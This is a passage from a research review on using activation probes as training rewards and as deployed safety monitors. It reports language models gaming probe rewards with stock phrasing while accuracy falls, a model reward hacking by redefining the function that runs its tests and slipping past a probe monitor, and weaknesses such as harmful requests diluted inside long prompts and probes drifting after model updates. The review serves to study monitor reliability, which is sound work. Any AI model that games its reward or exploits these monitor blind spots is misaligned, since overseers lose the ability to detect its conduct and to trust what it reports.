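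Interventions, which replace a concept's activation with the correct value, can also cause a failure that resembles extremal Goodhart. A final stage that has learned to use the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 may never have been trained on an activation of exactly 1, so the correct value can fall outside the range in which its rule worked. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term helps by including corrected values in training, which widens that range, but the model can still carry extra information elsewhere.

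## Experiments that reward a language model for a concept score

In a bottleneck model, training on the final task changes a concept activation as a side effect. Several research groups have instead trained language models directly to raise or lower a concept score. One experiment failed completely, while another produced a large and apparently real improvement.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model writes a batch of answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Probes are an attractive source of rewards because they are cheap. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for their probes.

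### A correctness probe as the only reward

The clearest failure comes from *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the player must combine three or four small integers, using each once, to reach a target. A short program can check the answer exactly. The model had already learned from worked solutions, and 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the program's check as the reward raised its success rate on a small test set from 28.6% to 53.5%.

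They trained a linear probe on this improved model's activations at the end of its written reasoning to predict whether its next equation would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on 406 new problems. The same kind of probe had an AUROC of only 0.56 at random points in the reasoning.

The probe worked well for choosing among finished solutions. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the system answered only if the score passed 0.86, it answered about half the problems and got 98% of those right. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, choosing among 16 solutions still added 8.6 points.

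Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the entire reward and used the checking program only to record true accuracy. They ran this training twice, starting once from the improved model and once from the earlier model, which had been trained only on worked solutions.

| Training step | Improved model: probe score | Improved model: true accuracy | Earlier model: probe score | Earlier model: true accuracy |
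|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The improved model showed little sign of trouble for about 30 steps. Its accuracy dipped to 0.53 at step 30, but this could be chance, since the standard error is about 4 points if each accuracy figure comes from a batch of 128 solutions. Over the next 30 steps, the probe score rose from 0.55 to 0.95 and accuracy fell by 14 points. A developer who stopped a pilot at step 30 would have had almost no warning of this. The change looks abrupt, but with only one run from each starting point, it is unknown how much its timing would vary.

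When training started from the earlier model, the gap widened immediately. The probe had been trained on the improved model's activations, and it overestimated the earlier model's accuracy by 17 points before the model's training began.

### Style without correctness

Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to style. They counted how many of seven kinds of stock phrasing each solution contained, including "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and claims of verification such as "this works". The following figures compare two models trained from the same earlier model, using 8,000 solutions from each:

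| | Rewarded by the checking program | Rewarded by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Average number of markers | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Solutions with at least three markers | 15.1% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The model rewarded with the probe's score opened its solutions with "Let me analyze this step by step" whether or not they reached the target number. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

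The figures show that the model adopted the style, but they don't show that the probe had mostly measured style. In the model trained on the program's verdict, solutions with at least three markers were right about 67% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Such a weak link between markers and correctness can't account for an AUROC of 0.98. Part of the fall in correlation is also automatic, because there is less variation to correlate once every solution has three or more markers and few are correct. In the run that started from the improved model, the model found a different exploit, which was to write many answers one after another. Adding the phrases to ordinary solutions would show directly how much they raise the score, but the pair report no such test.

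Representational drift may also have contributed. The probe read activations from a copy of the model that the pair call frozen, but they reloaded that copy from the latest checkpoint each round. Because the copy changed along with the model in training, it couldn't be used to distinguish drift from misleading text, as a copy that stayed fixed could.

Under both explanations, this is a causal failure. Before training on the probe, answers that scored above 0.86 were right 98% of the time. After training, the average score was 0.99, but only 32% of the answers were right. The model reached scores that had been common before training, but it did so in ways that no longer went along with correct arithmetic.

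### Did the probe's direction become causal?

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that the probe's direction only predicted whether the model's answers were correct before training, but partly controlled it afterwards. They added a vector along that direction to the activations at the end of the reasoning, let the model finish its answer, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy after adding a random vector of the same size. Before training on the probe, the differences in accuracy at three vector sizes were −7, +2 and −3 points. Afterwards they were +4, +8 and −5 points. Yeung and Ramaswamy cite the +8 as evidence for their claim.

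The experiment is too small to support this. Each condition had about 97 partly written solutions. Accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction added and 17.0% with a random vector added, a difference with a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% interval of about −3 to +20 points. These estimates treat the two conditions as independent, and comparing them solution by solution might be more precise. The model scored 23.7% with no added vector, so adding the probe's direction improved accuracy by less than 2 points. Most of the 8-point difference came from the random vector lowering accuracy.

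The pair's other comparisons are inconclusive. They treat anything between −7 and +2 as no effect, but that range is just the spread of three noisy measurements. They also tested another direction that predicts correctness but was not part of the reward, and found a difference of −1.5 points. The gap between that and +8 is only slightly more than one standard error. Using about a thousand partial solutions per condition would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

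### Capped rewards and selection during training

Two other designs kept the checking program in the reward. The program gave 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for no readable answer. In the capped design, the reward was this value multiplied by the probe's score, so a wrong equation could earn at most 0.1. In the selection design, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training used only the four with the highest probe scores, with the program's value as their reward.

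| Reward | First answer correct | Average number of answers per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Program multiplied by probe | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Program, after selection by probe | 59.8% | 0.91 |

Neither design collapsed over 100 steps. The gains of 2.8 and 1.5 points are not significant when the analysis counts only one solution per problem, so the experiments show only that the probe did no visible harm. Both designs also depend on an exact check. Developers usually want an "unsupported claim" probe because they have no such check, and a cap based on another fallible score would be weaker.

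Selection by the probe still halved the number of answers the model gave per solution, to an average of 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the new style as committing early and getting it right, but that average means at least 9% of the solutions contained no answer.

They propose a safer use for the probe but have not yet tried it. Reinforcement learning usually compares each solution's reward with a baseline, such as the average reward of other solutions to the same problem. The probe's average score on those other solutions could be the baseline instead. This baseline doesn't depend on the solution being graded, so on average it doesn't change which solutions training favours.

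### Rewarding corrections with a frozen reader

Goodfire's experiment on hallucinations put far more restrictions around its probes. When the monitoring probes flag a claim, the model goes to a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. Prasad and colleagues then reward the reply according to several rules:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
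| Vague, or refers to the correction exercise itself | 0 |
| Takes a different action from the one it declares | 0 |
| Specific correction | Probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Correction that fails a stricter test of specificity | Probe score, capped at 0.65 |
| Retraction | Probe score, scaled so that it stays below 0.65 |

The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of Gemma, which also checked the text. Training included a KL penalty and a weight adjusted to target 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

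They needed that weight because admitting uncertainty is easier than finding the right fact. Early in training, after 60 steps, the model successfully retracted about 50% of correctly flagged claims but corrected fewer than 3%, down from 4% before training. After 360 steps, with the probes used to choose among 32 candidates, it retracted 32% and corrected 23%.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it does not come from the model writing more accurately by itself. The counts per long answer, averaged over three training runs, show the stages:

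| Stage | Hallucinated claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model writing alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With retractions and corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting claims it resolved and adding true claims it withdrew | 7.4 | 13 points |

Inserted corrections seem to make the model more careful in the text that follows. Even without training on the probe, the original model achieves a reduction of about 31% with the same monitor and its own inserted corrections, so the training accounts for roughly half of the 58% reduction.

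Several checks suggest that the reduction is real. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, versus 63.6 before training, so it wasn't just making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. But Gemini also produced the labels for the probes and graded the final results, with much the same prompts and tools. The team audited Gemini's judgements by hand, but any mistakes they missed would affect both the reward and the evaluation.

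### Whether the hallucination probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes by running them on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's. In the one training run they report for this test, the replies selected using the probes were equally successful either way. This rules out drift in the encoding serious enough to spoil the probes' ranking, but not text that misleads the probes in both models. The success rates, as Gemini judged them, rose during training, which is better evidence against such text.

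The monitoring probes, which were not part of the reward, also worked about as well after training. They detected about 62% of the original model's hallucinated claims and about 61% of the trained model's.

In one clear failure, the trained model almost never left a true claim unchanged when the monitor wrongly flagged it, whereas the original model did so between 29% and 44% of the time. The reward rules explain this, because maintaining a claim earned nothing even if it was true. The reward probes were also trained only on claims that Gemini judged unsupported, so their scores for retracting or "correcting" a true claim fell outside the labelled range. The failure was therefore partly extremal Goodhart and partly a fault in the rules. The damage was limited because the monitor wrongly flagged only about one claim per answer.

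The researchers warn that the model might learn to evade the probes with further optimization. Their results can't rule this out, because the rate of successful corrections was still rising when training ended at step 360. With more training, true quality might have peaked and begun to fall.

### Toxicity probes in two kinds of training

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two ways of using a probe on Gemma-3-1B. Each probe was a linear classifier trained on 500 of the model's replies to toxic comments. An existing toxicity classifier that reads text labeled the replies.

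In *preference training*, the starting model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The probe marked the reply with the lowest score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and training made preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, with the probe's score added to the loss:

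$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p(h).$$

$p(h)$ is the toxicity probability that the probe computes from the activations $h$. Training follows the slope of $p(h)$, so it can lower the score by changing the activations without changing any text.

The table below shows the share of toxic replies after training and the AUROC of three kinds of probe. "Unused" probes were trained on other data and were not used to train the language model, while "retrained" probes were trained on the finished model's activations. Before training, 22–23% of the model's replies were toxic.

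| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Unused probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
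| Fine-tuning with ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training reduced toxicity, and the probe used in training stayed accurate. With the fine-tuning penalty, the training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without it. A retrained probe reached 0.973, so the model still encoded toxicity in a form a probe could detect. Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining makes groups of spare probes largely unnecessary. That conclusion fits the fine-tuning results better than the preference results, where retrained probes did slightly worse than unused ones. This may be because a less toxic model provides fewer toxic examples to learn from, but nobody has tested that explanation.

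These results come from one run, and the toxicity rates are based on only 100 replies. The difference between 38% and 35% could easily be chance, and raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 produced no steady fall in toxicity. If the AUROCs also come from 100 replies, the values of 0.770 and 0.926 have standard errors of roughly 0.09 and 0.05. In that case, chance could also explain the surprising result that training on the text classifier damaged probes more than training on a probe did.

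AUROC depends only on how the scores rank replies, so it can also stay high when a monitor's fixed threshold no longer catches toxic ones. The researchers suspect that the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies without changing their order much. Suppose a toxic reply's score falls from 0.9 to 0.25 and a harmless one's from 0.3 to 0.05. The toxic reply still ranks higher, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 now lets both through. The developer could fix this with a new threshold, but would need fresh labels to set it.

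Wehner and Fritz suggest that the two methods differ because preference training encourages the model to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected replies, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that the probe was used only to select the preferred replies, and it scored every reply before training began. Later activations couldn't affect that selection, so training didn't reward the model for changing its activations.

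### Newer tests with larger models

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later study from Goodfire, separated the two routes by which training can change a probe's score. Let $s_\theta(\tau)$ be the score of a text $\tau$ and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that the model writes it. In simplified form, the slope of the average score is

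$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The first term changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes the score of a text it has already written. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, while the fine-tuning penalty from Wehner and Fritz uses the second. Dropping the second term removes the direct pressure to change the encoding, but a text's score can still change because the activations shift as the weights change.

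In an experiment on *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the task, Fel and colleagues found that including the second term seriously damaged the original probe even when it suppressed the hacking, though a refitted linear probe could still detect the hacking. In an experiment on harmful answers, rewards from a frozen copy led to less harm at the same level of usefulness than rewards from probes that the researchers kept updating, and preserved detection better. This is the most direct evidence so far for using a frozen reader.

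The experiments also included models of up to 32 billion parameters, using a penalty on how far the model's preferences depend on a "sycophancy" direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while the AUROC of a refitted probe stayed at 1. The mechanism was easiest to see in an image classifier that had to recognize birds without relying on the background. When the penalty applied to one fixed direction, the network moved the background information to a direction the penalty didn't cover, which is called representational drift. Periodically re-estimating the direction limited this drift.

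*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result for refitted probes. After training against harmfulness and honesty probes, newly fitted linear probes still separated harmful from benign text almost as well as in the original model. For harmfulness, this was true whether the training probe was frozen or retrained during training. The information evidently survives this kind of training, but a developer who keeps using the old probe may be unable to read it.

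Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) obtained much worse results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Their model, Qwen3-4B, could pass programming exercises honestly or cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. They ran a probe on the model's activations as it trained and reduced its reward whenever the probe detected cheating. The model still learned to cheat in most of the ten training runs.

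The failures came in a consistent order. The model first found cheating solutions that the probe would have missed from the beginning. Its encoding drifted away from the probe only later, when cheating was already common. This drift occurred even without the second term in the formula above, so an ordinary penalty on the reward is enough to cause it.

Wong and colleagues then replaced the probe with artificial monitors that had access to the true answer but gave the wrong one at random. Monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time prevented cheating as well as, or better than, real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. With the 90% monitor, the average reward was about 0.8 for an attempt to cheat and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and no style of cheating could improve the odds. These results are direct evidence that the pattern of a probe's errors can matter more than their number,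 as the mathematical models predicted for errors that depend on the kind of answer.

Discarding flagged solutions instead of penalizing them prevented drift completely, but the model still learned the kinds of cheating that the probe missed. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating better but caused more drift. At the heaviest setting, with a penalty proportional to the score, 40% of runs ended with the model writing only incorrect solutions.

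The team trained another probe on examples of cheating from earlier runs, and it kept cheating low in new ones. But drift lowered the probe's scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would have been a poor monitor afterwards.

A model can also exploit style when its monitor isn't a probe. When Wong and colleagues used another language model to judge the text, the share of cheating solutions with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge was less accurate on those solutions.

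### Why the outcomes differ

The experiments differ in several respects at once:

| Experiment | What the probe read | Other limits on training | Model | Main failure and its variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | A copy reloaded each round | A very weak KL penalty | 0.5 billion parameters | Style without correctness, possibly with drift: causal |
| Prasad and colleagues | A frozen copy | Text checks, caps, KL penalty | 12 billion | Withdrawal of true claims: partly extremal |
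| Wehner and Fritz, preferences | The starting model, once | Penalty for leaving the starting model | 1 billion | None clear |
| Wehner and Fritz, fine-tuning | The current model, with its slope | Loss for predicting text | 1 billion | Slight loss of accuracy, perhaps from drift: causal |
| Wong and colleagues | The current model | Reward for passing tests, KL penalty | 4 billion | Missed kinds of cheating, then drift: causal |

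Researchers have tested only some of these differences separately. Fel and colleagues' comparisons support using a frozen reader and keeping the probe's slope out of training. The random monitors show that the pattern of errors matters. Yeung and Ramaswamy's capped design shows that an exact check can prevent a collapse. But Prasad and colleagues report no training run without their text checks or caps, so they may have been essential or nearly irrelevant.

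Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model probably wouldn't have been enough to prevent the Countdown failure. If stock phrases raise the probe's score, they raise it in a frozen copy too. The labels may have mattered more. Prasad and colleagues trained their correction probe on about 489,000 graded correction attempts, 73% of which failed to fix the error, so looking like a correction didn't guarantee a high label. In Countdown, correct solutions tended to have the approved style, and the probe had no matched examples to separate correctness from style. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training on such examples, but nobody has yet checked whether the resulting probe would still work when used as a reward.

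The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast in any simple way. Goodfire's model trained on about 11.8 million replies over 360 steps, while the Countdown model failed within 100 steps with batches of 128. But Goodfire's learning rate was only a tenth as large, and the two studies don't report a common measure of how far their models moved. Other studies give some evidence on task and model size. Wong and colleagues found that their basic probe penalty also failed to reduce sycophancy in a medical chat task and hallucination in a biography task. Fel and colleagues' sycophancy penalty worked in models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. But neither the Countdown team nor the hallucination team tried its probe reward on another task or a model of another size, so task or model size could still explain part of the contrast between those two studies.

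None of the failures requires the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Wong and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because the reward for passing tests gave the model an incentive to evade the probe. But cheating that the probe misses can become more common simply because it earns reward, even if the model isn't trying to deceive the probe.

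## Evidence from monitors in use and from routine model updates

In the experiments described so far, training directly optimized the score. Most monitors are not used as training targets. Developers train a probe, set a threshold and leave both unchanged. But users submit new kinds of text and engineers update the model, and either change can make a monitor unreliable even if nobody is optimizing against it.

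### Cyber-misuse probes on Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on a monitor of this kind. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The concept is hard to separate from similar ones because a request to exploit a flaw in a program looks much like a request to find and fix it.

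The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. The team made long attacks by inserting harmful requests into similar collections of code.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. In a long prompt, the many harmless tokens pull the average down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 harmful tokens score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the monitor flags any average above zero. A 500-token prompt averages 1.2, so the monitor flags it. A 900,000-token prompt averages −0.999, close to the −1 it would average without the harmful tokens, so the monitor misses it.

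An *attention probe* learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the ordinary tokens in a long prompt can still outweigh the harmful ones. If each harmful token had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens would have 99.6% of the total weight in the short prompt and only 10% in the long one.

Using the highest token score instead of an average prevents this dilution but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores too high, and these errors are independent, a 500-token prompt has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Keeping the best of $n$ answers has the same regressional effect, but here the probe's own formula makes the selection.

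| Method | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | False alarms, long prompts | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention training, then highest token score | 1.9% | 8.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
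| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The team chose the fourth method for further tests. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a long prompt can't dilute the score and a single misread token has less effect. Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also found a probe that handled long prompts, with 1.7% false alarms and 4.8% missed attacks.

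A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that judges the same prompts. The team's overall error measure gives false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. By that measure, the chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the paper's claim that probes outperform language models doesn't hold for this probe alone. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones worked better than using either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The paper gives the share of cases passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

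Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates they give come from test sets, not live service, and they include no schedule for retesting the probes. Besides the gap in length, the training set had only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and the chosen probe missed 26% of such attacks in the tests.

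The failure on long prompts resembles extremal Goodhart because it appeared outside the range the developers had labelled. It isn't a Goodhart effect, though, because that requires optimization, and a user who pastes in a large body of code isn't optimizing anything. But an optimizer could find the same weakness, so a monitor that fails on unusual but innocent inputs probably shouldn't be used as a training target.

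The tests don't show where between 10,000 and 900,000 tokens the early probes stopped working. In the invented example, the average falls smoothly as the prompt gets longer and crosses zero at 1,100 tokens. Because the threshold is fixed, this gradual decline makes any one request change abruptly from flagged to passed. Different requests would cross the threshold at different lengths, so the share of missed attacks would probably rise more smoothly.

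### Frozen probes on updated models

Developers also update the model that a probe reads. *Quantization* stores the model's weights with less numerical precision so that running it takes fewer computing resources. *LoRA* fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether probes trained before such updates still work afterwards.

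Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect four concepts: harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse as opposed to safe ones that merely sound dangerous. He froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of model update: five forms of quantization, three LoRA runs (for general instructions, safety and privacy), the same three with the added weights merged into the model, and one *QLoRA* run, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. Three forms of quantization weren't available for Gemma, so six layers with five probes per layer gave 2,520 cases in total.

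| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC down by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because its designers try to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports a smaller check with a similar result for quantization, which changed the separation between concepts in Llama-3.1-8B by at most 4.4%.

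The median for LoRA is close to the cut-off for a large drop, which could suggest that most monitors weaken by a similar, modest amount. If they did, few would become unusable, since even the typical private-information probe would fall only from 0.85 to about 0.81. But one case in seven fell below 0.70. The losses must therefore be very uneven, with half the cases losing less than 0.037 and a long tail losing far more. Much of that tail belongs to one concept:

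| Concept | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | AUROC down by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Private information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |

These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of each concept's cases are quantization, which caused only 16 large drops in the whole benchmark. At least 344 of the 360 large drops for private information therefore came from fine-tuning, which is about 82% of that concept's fine-tuning cases. For refusal, at most 12% of fine-tuning cases had large drops. After fine-tuning, a developer should expect a private-information probe to break and a refusal probe to weaken slightly, so an average over the two would not describe either accurately.

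Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the contrast. Some of the fine-tuning deliberately changed how the model handles private information. The private-information probes also started closest to 0.70, so a smaller drop was enough to make them count as unusable.

Many of the 2,520 cases are not independent of one another. Merging LoRA weights into a model barely changes what it computes, so the 1,680 fine-tuning cases come from only eight separate training runs. The benchmark also has a single author, uses small open models and linear probes, and tests the high-stakes concept with artificial templates.

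Another experiment casts some doubt on how robust refusal probes are. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse requests and tested probes on the data set that Duan used for refusal. Ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 points of AUROC on average, compared with Duan's median loss of half a point. The two studies fine-tuned their models and averaged their results differently, and either difference could explain the gap.

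### Repairing a probe without new labels

A fall in AUROC could mean that the updated model no longer distinguishes the concept, or that it encodes the same distinction differently. To tell which, Duan used *realignment*, running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map $A$ that converts the new activations into the old ones. The repaired score for a prompt $x$ is $h(A\phi'(x))$, where $h$ is the frozen probe and $\phi'(x)$ is the new model's activations.

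The map is fitted without labels, so it can't relearn the concept and can only restore a distinction that the updated model still makes. In a set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all 111. Control maps, fitted to mismatched pairs of activations or chosen as random rotations, made the probes much worse. Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but typical results were much better. Private-information probes returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the updates.

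This is good evidence that fine-tuning caused representational drift, which is a causal failure. In a separate check on 42 cases, newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Realignment is stronger evidence than retraining because it leaves the probe unchanged.

Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the need for repair. They describe each example by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of reference examples, and train the probe on these angles. If an update rotates the whole encoding, the reference activations rotate too, so the angles stay the same. Their probes held up better than ordinary probes after updates, though an update that moved only one concept could still change the angles.

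### A threshold can fail while AUROC stays the same

Wehner and Fritz suspected that their toxicity penalty had lowered all the scores without changing their order much. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a clear case of this in a model trained against a frozen probe. Scores fell for both harmful and harmless text. The average harmful text ended up on the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the two kinds remained easy to separate.

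The same thing can happen when nobody trains on the probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second data set, for 18 cases in all. Three of the cases show the range of results:

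| Update | False alarms | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, from base model to instruction-following model | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | About 1% → about 0.06% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last stage of training | About 1% → about 1% | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one, but none of the 18 met Duan's criteria for a stale probe. A small shift in scores is enough to cause this. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases false alarms to 15% but doesn't change the AUROC, because the scores stay in the same order. In most of the cases Shire and Kim studied, changes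 in the mean and spread of the harmless scores accounted for most of the change in false alarms.

They also looked at how quickly the damage appears, which Duan's benchmark can't show because it includes only one amount of training per update. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on safety data and tested every second layer. In the worst layer, false alarms were about 21 times their intended rate after 25 training steps, 10 times after 100 steps, and between 10 and 15 times after 400. With general instruction data, they were only 1.6 times the intended rate after 25 steps. The damage from safety training appeared very early and didn't build up steadily, so a developer who retested only after a long training run would have found it too late. Each data set had only one training run, and the timing might differ in another run.

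Realignment did not reliably repair thresholds. With one way of fitting the map, false alarm rates were still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases tested, and with another, in 13 of the 27. Shire and Kim got better results with a simpler repair. They scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In all nine cases where they report this repair, false alarms returned to within about 2% of the intended rate. The new threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, though. In the first Mistral case, detection fell from 40% before the update to 35% with the new threshold.

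### When to retest a monitor

Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. He also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only facts known before the update, such as its kind and how well the probe separates its training examples. For kinds of update absent from the model's training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual damage, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For a language model absent from that data, its predictions were barely better than those averages. Duan proposes using the predictions to decide which monitors to check first, not to justify skipping checks.

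Shire and Kim recommend measuring false alarms after every update. Their results suggest that Duan's exception for quantization may be too generous for a monitor with a strict threshold, since his criteria missed every threshold failure they found. But they didn't test quantization, so this is still an open question.

### What developers can learn from live traffic

Developers rarely know the true value of the intended concept for a live prompt. They see how many prompts the monitor flags, and reviewers may check some of the flagged ones. The second Mistral case in the table shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful:

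| What the developers could measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts flagged | 1.07% | 0.09% |
| Share of flagged prompts that are harmful | 7% | 40% |
| Share of harmful prompts missed | 26% | 63% |

Developers can measure the first two rows during ordinary operation, and both look like improvements. Reviewers have less than a tenth of the work and far fewer false alarms. Only the last row shows that the monitor now misses most of the attacks, and measuring it requires finding harmful prompts among those the monitor didn't flag.

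Random checks of passed prompts are a slow way to do this. About one passed prompt in 3,800 is a missed attack before the update, and about one in 1,600 afterwards. If reviewers read 1,000 passed prompts, they have a 77% chance of finding no missed attack before the update and a 53% chance afterwards, so a clean sample would be very weak evidence of whether the monitor had broken.

Stored prompts are more useful. The developers already know that some of them are harmless, so they can measure false alarms after an update without new labels. To measure misses, they also need stored prompts labelled as harmful. Running both sets through the new model isolates the effect of the update, because the prompts stay the same.

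But a fixed test set can't reveal a failure caused by new kinds of prompt. The probe that averaged over tokens caught 86% of short attacks but missed nearly every long one, so a developer who retested it every week on short attacks would have kept getting 86%. The developer could easily record the length of live prompts without labelling them, and so notice that users had started sending much longer text. The developer could then test the monitor on long prompts made the way Kramár and colleagues made theirs. They inserted requests already labelled as harmful at the beginning, near the end and at the end of long collections of code, so experts didn't have to read and label a million tokens at a time.

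## Robustness tests against deliberate opposition

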